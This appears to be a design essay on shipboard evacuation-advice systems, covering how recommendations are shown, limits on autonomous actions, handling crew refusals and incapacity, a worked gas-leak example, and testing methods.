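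Bad advice in drills might teach crews to ignore the system altogether. In the maze experiment, trust fell by half after one failure. Mixing in good advice and explaining each error should reduce this danger. This rule is based on judgement, because nobody knows whether such drills improve decisions in a real evacuation.

### What the system tells the crew

A recommendation needs five parts. On a flooding ferry, they might be:

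- Recommendation: abandon ship.
- Probability: 70% chance of capsize within an hour.
- Time left: start boarding within 15 minutes.
- Main evidence: three adjacent compartments are flooding.
- What would change the estimate: finding compartment three dry.

The fixed order resembles the procedural language of aviation radio, in which the speaker of each message names a quantity and gives its value, and the listener acknowledges it in a set form. EASA expects such language to reduce misunderstandings, though it is less flexible than ordinary speech.

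EASA also advises short explanations when time is critical, with more detail on request, and suggests that a real-time explanation may sometimes have no benefit. An evacuation adviser should still give one line of evidence. Without it, a sailor who has just walked through compartment three would not know that what he saw matters. The experiments with guide robots give some support for keeping the explanation short, since a longer one took more time and persuaded no more people.

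A short message works better if the crew already know how the system interprets the ship's condition. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) examine how an automated crewmate could replace one of two pilots. They want the system to keep the remaining pilot informed throughout the flight, because a pilot in an emergency may have no time to absorb an assessment very different from their own. A ship's system could do the same by displaying its estimate of stability every day, which would also let the crew notice a wrong cargo weight before it mattered.

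After giving its recommendation, the system should prompt the crew to report what they can see. Alves and colleagues cite a study of pilots' safety reports in which disagreements over how to evaluate shared information were significantly harder to resolve than gaps in information. If the crew and the system still disagree once they have the same facts, the system should stop requesting observations, show the assumptions behind its estimate and, if there is time, connect the master to a specialist ashore.

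Questions take time, so the system should ask only those whose answers could change its recommendation. Suppose the chance of a gas leak on the workboat is 95%. If a sailor without a meter checked and found no sign of gas, the chance would fall only to 79%. The crew should still leave at 79%, so asking him to check would only delay them.

The same reasoning limits quick checks. If a ship will float for at least 50 minutes and the evacuation takes 30, the crew has time for a five-minute check. If it will float for only 32 minutes, the crew should start leaving, unless they can prepare the boats while somebody checks.

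### What it may do without asking

| Action | May the system do it alone? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sound the muster signal | Yes, if the crew agreed beforehand | Evidence: an earlier muster could have saved lives on the Costa Concordia |
| Light escape routes and power up the launching gear | Yes | Judgement: people can undo it |
| Alert the coastguard and nearby ships | Yes, as a possible emergency | Judgement: help takes time to arrive |
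| Close watertight doors | No, it may only recommend it | Judgement: open doors can sink a ship, but closing them can trap people |
| Sound the signal to abandon ship | Only under an incapacity exception | Law, and injuries in needless evacuations |
| Launch boats, or lock boats or exits | Never | Judgement: a mistake could be fatal and irreversible |
| Hide or exaggerate a danger | Never | Calculation and judgement |

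Automatic musters could wear a crew out, since only about one in six of the workboat's better gas alarms was real. The working agreement should therefore limit them. After three false musters in a month, for example, the system might stop calling musters and only recommend them until an engineer finds the cause.

The rules ban locking exits because designers may not foresee every danger. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and over 45% of those cases involved a malfunction that had no procedure. People sometimes find solutions that no procedure covers, and a locked exit could prevent a crew from using one. The analysis covered only successful interventions, so it doesn't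 show how often pilots make things worse.

Exaggerating a risk to make crews leave sooner can put them in greater danger. Crews often wait too long, so if they usually ignore a 10% risk, a designer might display it as 40%. This could save lives in a rough sea. But in a storm, where 40% was the workboat's threshold for evacuating, the crew would get into the raft and each face a 20% risk of death, compared with 5% if they stayed. Crews who discovered the exaggeration would also start discounting every figure, including the accurate ones.

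The usual reason for hiding a danger is fear of panic. Proulx and Sime (1991), in *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, studied evacuations of an underground station in Newcastle, England. With only an alarm, people took up to nine minutes to leave. With announcements, staff directions or visual displays as well, they took one to seven minutes. Passengers on a ship likewise need to know what has happened and where to go, although they may not need to know the probability of capsize.

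Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* describes a very different design, for people ashore who supervise several uncrewed ships. When something goes wrong, a display shows the problem, the system's intended action and a timer. If the operator does nothing before the timer runs out, the system acts, though it may start sooner. This avoids handing control to someone who is unprepared, as happened when the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

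The argument for letting the system act when the operator doesn't answer is strong for steering, because a moving ship will hit something or miss it either way. It is weaker for abandoning ship, since a busy master's silence is poor evidence that he wants people in the boats. But doing nothing can be fatal too, so a reasonable compromise is for the timer to end in a muster, which people can reverse. Porathe's design is a concept that users had not tested, so neither version has experimental support.

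### After the crew refuse

When the crew reject a recommendation, the system should help them carry out their own choice. If they stay on a flooding ship, it should track the pumps, watch the water level and keep the launching gear ready. If they leave against its advice, it should list the doors and hatches to close on the way out. Closing them might have saved Helge Ingstad. EASA similarly wants systems that can "process and act upon a proposal rejection".

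Alves and colleagues recommend that pilots be able to explicitly record their disagreement as well as override the machine, so that engineers can study the case later. On a ship, the master could press one button and choose a reason: he has other information, he doubts the estimate, or he weighs the outcomes differently. He should also be able to reject the system's advice without giving a reason, because giving one could delay more urgent work.

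The system should then keep monitoring and show its current estimate without repeating its advice aloud. It should speak again in only three circumstances:

- New evidence changes which option is best.
- An observation that the crew relied on turns out to be wrong.
- The time left has fallen to the time needed to get everyone off, plus a margin agreed beforehand.

Holbrook's experiments support this restraint, since robots that voiced their disagreement changed slightly more minds without offering any new evidence.

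Restraint could be disastrous if the master has fixed on a wrong idea. Alves and colleagues describe an airliner whose captain became absorbed in an unfamiliar approach procedure and did not respond when the first officer told him several times to stop descending. The crew corrected the descent only after an air traffic controller warned them. So if the master does not acknowledge the final warning, the system should alert his deputy and the shore expert, who would gain no authority over the decision but could speak to him. This rule is mainly a judgement, because a single incident is thin evidence.

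The system should record its advice, the readings behind it, and the crew's decision and reasons. The master should be able to add a short voice note, such as "compartment three is dry, I have just been there". The company should agree not to punish a refusal that was reasonable given the evidence.

### The workboat, minute by minute

The workboat is again in a rough sea with six people aboard. The risks of death are the same as before: 50% for staying with a leak, 5% for leaving at once and 15% for escaping from a leak after a check. The boat now has two portable gas meters, which sailors can lower through a hatch on a line without going below. Each meter detects 95% of leaks and gives a false reading of gas 5% of the time. The meters do not react to cleaning solvent.

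| Minute | New evidence | Chance of a leak | Recommendation | What the crew do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A gas detector sounds | 16% | Put on lifejackets, ready the raft and lower a meter | Start preparing |
| 2 | A second detector sounds | 78% | Leave now | Refuse |
| 3 | The master reports spilled solvent near both detectors | 16% to 78% | Leave, unless at least 80% sure that solvent set off both | Stay and lower the meter |
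| 5 | The meter finds no gas | 1% to 16% | Stay, keep the raft ready and use the other meter | Agree |
| 8 | The other meter finds no gas | 1% or less | Stay and ventilate | Stow the raft |

At first, checking is the best option because it gives each person a risk of about 2.9%, compared with 5% for leaving immediately. The second detector has its own sensor and the same error rates as the first, so its alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 19. This raises the risk of checking to about 13%, so the recommendation changes to leaving.

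The master refuses to leave because a drum of solvent has split open below, and he thinks the fumes set off both detectors. The system has no data on this solvent, so it cannot give a single reliable probability of a leak. The chance is 78% if the two alarms are independent, but 16% or lower if the solvent caused both, because the second alarm then adds no evidence. Checking is better than leaving only when the chance of a leak is below about 29%. With the cautious figure of 16%, staying to check is justified only if the master is at least about 80% sure of his explanation. The system displays the 80% figure, records his reason and does not repeat the order to leave.

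Each clear meter reading divides the odds by 19, which cancels the effect of one alarm. After the first clear reading, another check is the best option across the range from 1% to 16%, assuming the raft is still ready and the two meters' errors are independent.

If the first meter had found gas, the chance of a leak would have been between 78% and 99%. The system would have repeated its advice to leave, because solvent could not explain the reading. Leaving then would have carried a 15% risk, up from 5% at minute two, when the crew chose to stay.

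The clear readings don't prove that the master was right to refuse. If he had been only half sure about the solvent, the chance of a leak would have been about 47%. Waiting for the meter would then have raised each person's risk from 5% to about 8%, whatever the meter later showed.

### When no one can decide

An incapacity exception is more useful in a space capsule, where the crew are already strapped in, than on a ship. A machine can launch a lifeboat but cannot carry unconscious people to it, and anyone who woke up later would find the boat gone. On a ship, the exception should therefore cover only a distress call and the signal to abandon ship. The signal could help people who are too dazed to decide but can still follow an instruction. If fit passengers are aboard with no officers, they can decide for themselves, and the system should advise them step by step.

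**Trigger.** In the Colorado emergency, low cabin pressure triggered Garmin's Autoland although both pilots were conscious. A ship's trigger should require evidence about the people as well as the danger:

- The estimated danger stays far above the agreed threshold.
- Nobody on the list of successors answers repeated calls at any station.
- A separate sign suggests incapacity, such as toxic gas in the occupied compartments.

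The separate sign matters because people often fail to answer when they are busy. Suppose the crew are incapacitated in five of 1,000 serious alarms. They answer none of those five, and they also fail to answer 2% of the other 995, or about 20. If silence alone triggered the exception, 80% of activations would be false. If the separate sign were also required, and it appeared in 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, the system would make about 4.5 correct activations and one false one. The false share would fall to about 18%, but the system would miss one real case in ten.

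**Warning.** Before acting, the system should announce throughout the ship what it is about to do, when, and how to stop it. Two minutes' warning might be enough on a slowly flooding ship. The distress call should report "no response from the crew", which the system has observed, rather than "crew incapacitated", which it has only inferred. Autoland's broadcast in Colorado stated such an inference as fact.

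Anyone aboard should be able to cancel the countdown with one press at any station, without a password. Ordinary actions, such as speaking over the ship's address system, should cancel it too. Alves and colleagues describe an accident at Nagoya in Japan in which, just before landing, a crew accidentally engaged a mode that made the aircraft climb. The first officer pushed the nose down, but the autopilot was designed not to disconnect in response to force on the controls at that height. The aircraft stalled and the crew could not recover.

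A person confused by smoke might cancel an evacuation that everyone needs. But cancelling shows that somebody can respond, so the system should go back to advising that person. If that person then stops answering, the countdown can begin again. This could delay evacuation by several minutes in a real emergency. Designers who accept that delay are judging that a false order to leave, in a storm and with the master awake, would do more harm.

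Official guidance on this situation is still developing. EASA (2026) has proposed extending its guidance to operations where the human is remote or absent and invited comments until 12 August.

### Other hard cases

Advice is useless if a danger leaves 10 seconds to act and a person needs 20 to read the message and respond. Neogi and colleagues warn that designers may not be able to rely on a pilot to handle a fault if the pilot lacks the time, awareness or skill. The remedy may be an earlier warning or a drilled response, as when cabin crew use their right to start an evacuation in obvious danger. If only a separate automatic device, such as a launch escape system, is fast enough, engineers should approve it as an automatic system and not present it as an adviser.

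When the crew is divided, the system should show everyone the same estimate and should not count as a vote. It can calculate whether the crew could safely separate, given the number of boats and the people needed to run the pumps. Some masters may feel that a shared display undermines their orders, which is a real danger if people start leaving without coordination. But the master can still keep final authority when everyone sees the estimate, and a junior engineer may notice that it depends on a broken sensor.

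When a crewed ship loses contact with shore, the decision stays with the people aboard. The display should show how old the last advice from shore is, because a compartment that was dry 20 minutes ago may have flooded since. Porathe proposes running a copy of the ship's system ashore on the same data, so that it can predict events for a short time after the link fails. Rescuers could use the copy to plan, but it would soon be out of date and would not show doors the crew had closed since losing contact.

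EASA wants a system to recognise when it has stopped working, when its output is wrong and when the information it depends on is unreliable. When a sensor fault is suspected, an evacuation adviser should also calculate its recommendation with and without that sensor. If the recommendation is the same, the crew don't need to work out whether the sensor is faulty before they decide. If it differs, they know to check the sensor first.

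Crews might call any inconvenient sensor faulty, and a system that learned from them could make this worse. Neogi and colleagues describe software that learned when a pilot wanted to hear about errors in navigation sensors. It gave fewer false alarms when it could learn different preferences for different phases of a flight. A gas alarm that learned the same way from a crew who dismissed every warning might stop sounding. Between voyages, engineers should therefore review any change to the alarm thresholds. This recommendation is a judgement and has not been tested.

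### How to test the system

Aviation has no established test that designers could adopt. Neogi and colleagues report that the industry lacks an agreed best-practice document for validating how humans and machines interact. Alves and colleagues think that only simulation, experiment and experience can show whether a pilot and an automated crewmate can discuss a problem productively.

Engineers could first test the system's estimates by running it on records of damaged ships, including ships that stayed afloat, and checking whether about 30% of those given a 30% chance of sinking actually sank. They should also feed it readings from one faulty sensor through two displays, cut its power and break the link to shore. The IMO recommends that each autonomous system be able to detect when it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, so some tests should run it outside those conditions.

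Next, experienced crews would face emergencies in a simulator. One group would see only the sensor readings, and another would also receive recommendations, including some wrong ones to stay and some wrong ones to leave. Researchers would compare how many people survive and how often crews follow good and bad advice. If 50% of one group and 70% of the other reject bad advice, a study needs about 93 crews per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller trials could still reveal a confusing display.

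The incapacity exception needs a long trial at sea in which the system records when it would have acted but does not act. Even after 3,000 ship-days without a false trigger, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000 ship-days. At that rate, a fleet of 100 ships would have about 36 false triggers a year.

Designers should decide before the trials what result would count as failure. If crews who receive recommendations do no better than crews who see only the readings, the designers should remove the recommendations and keep the display.
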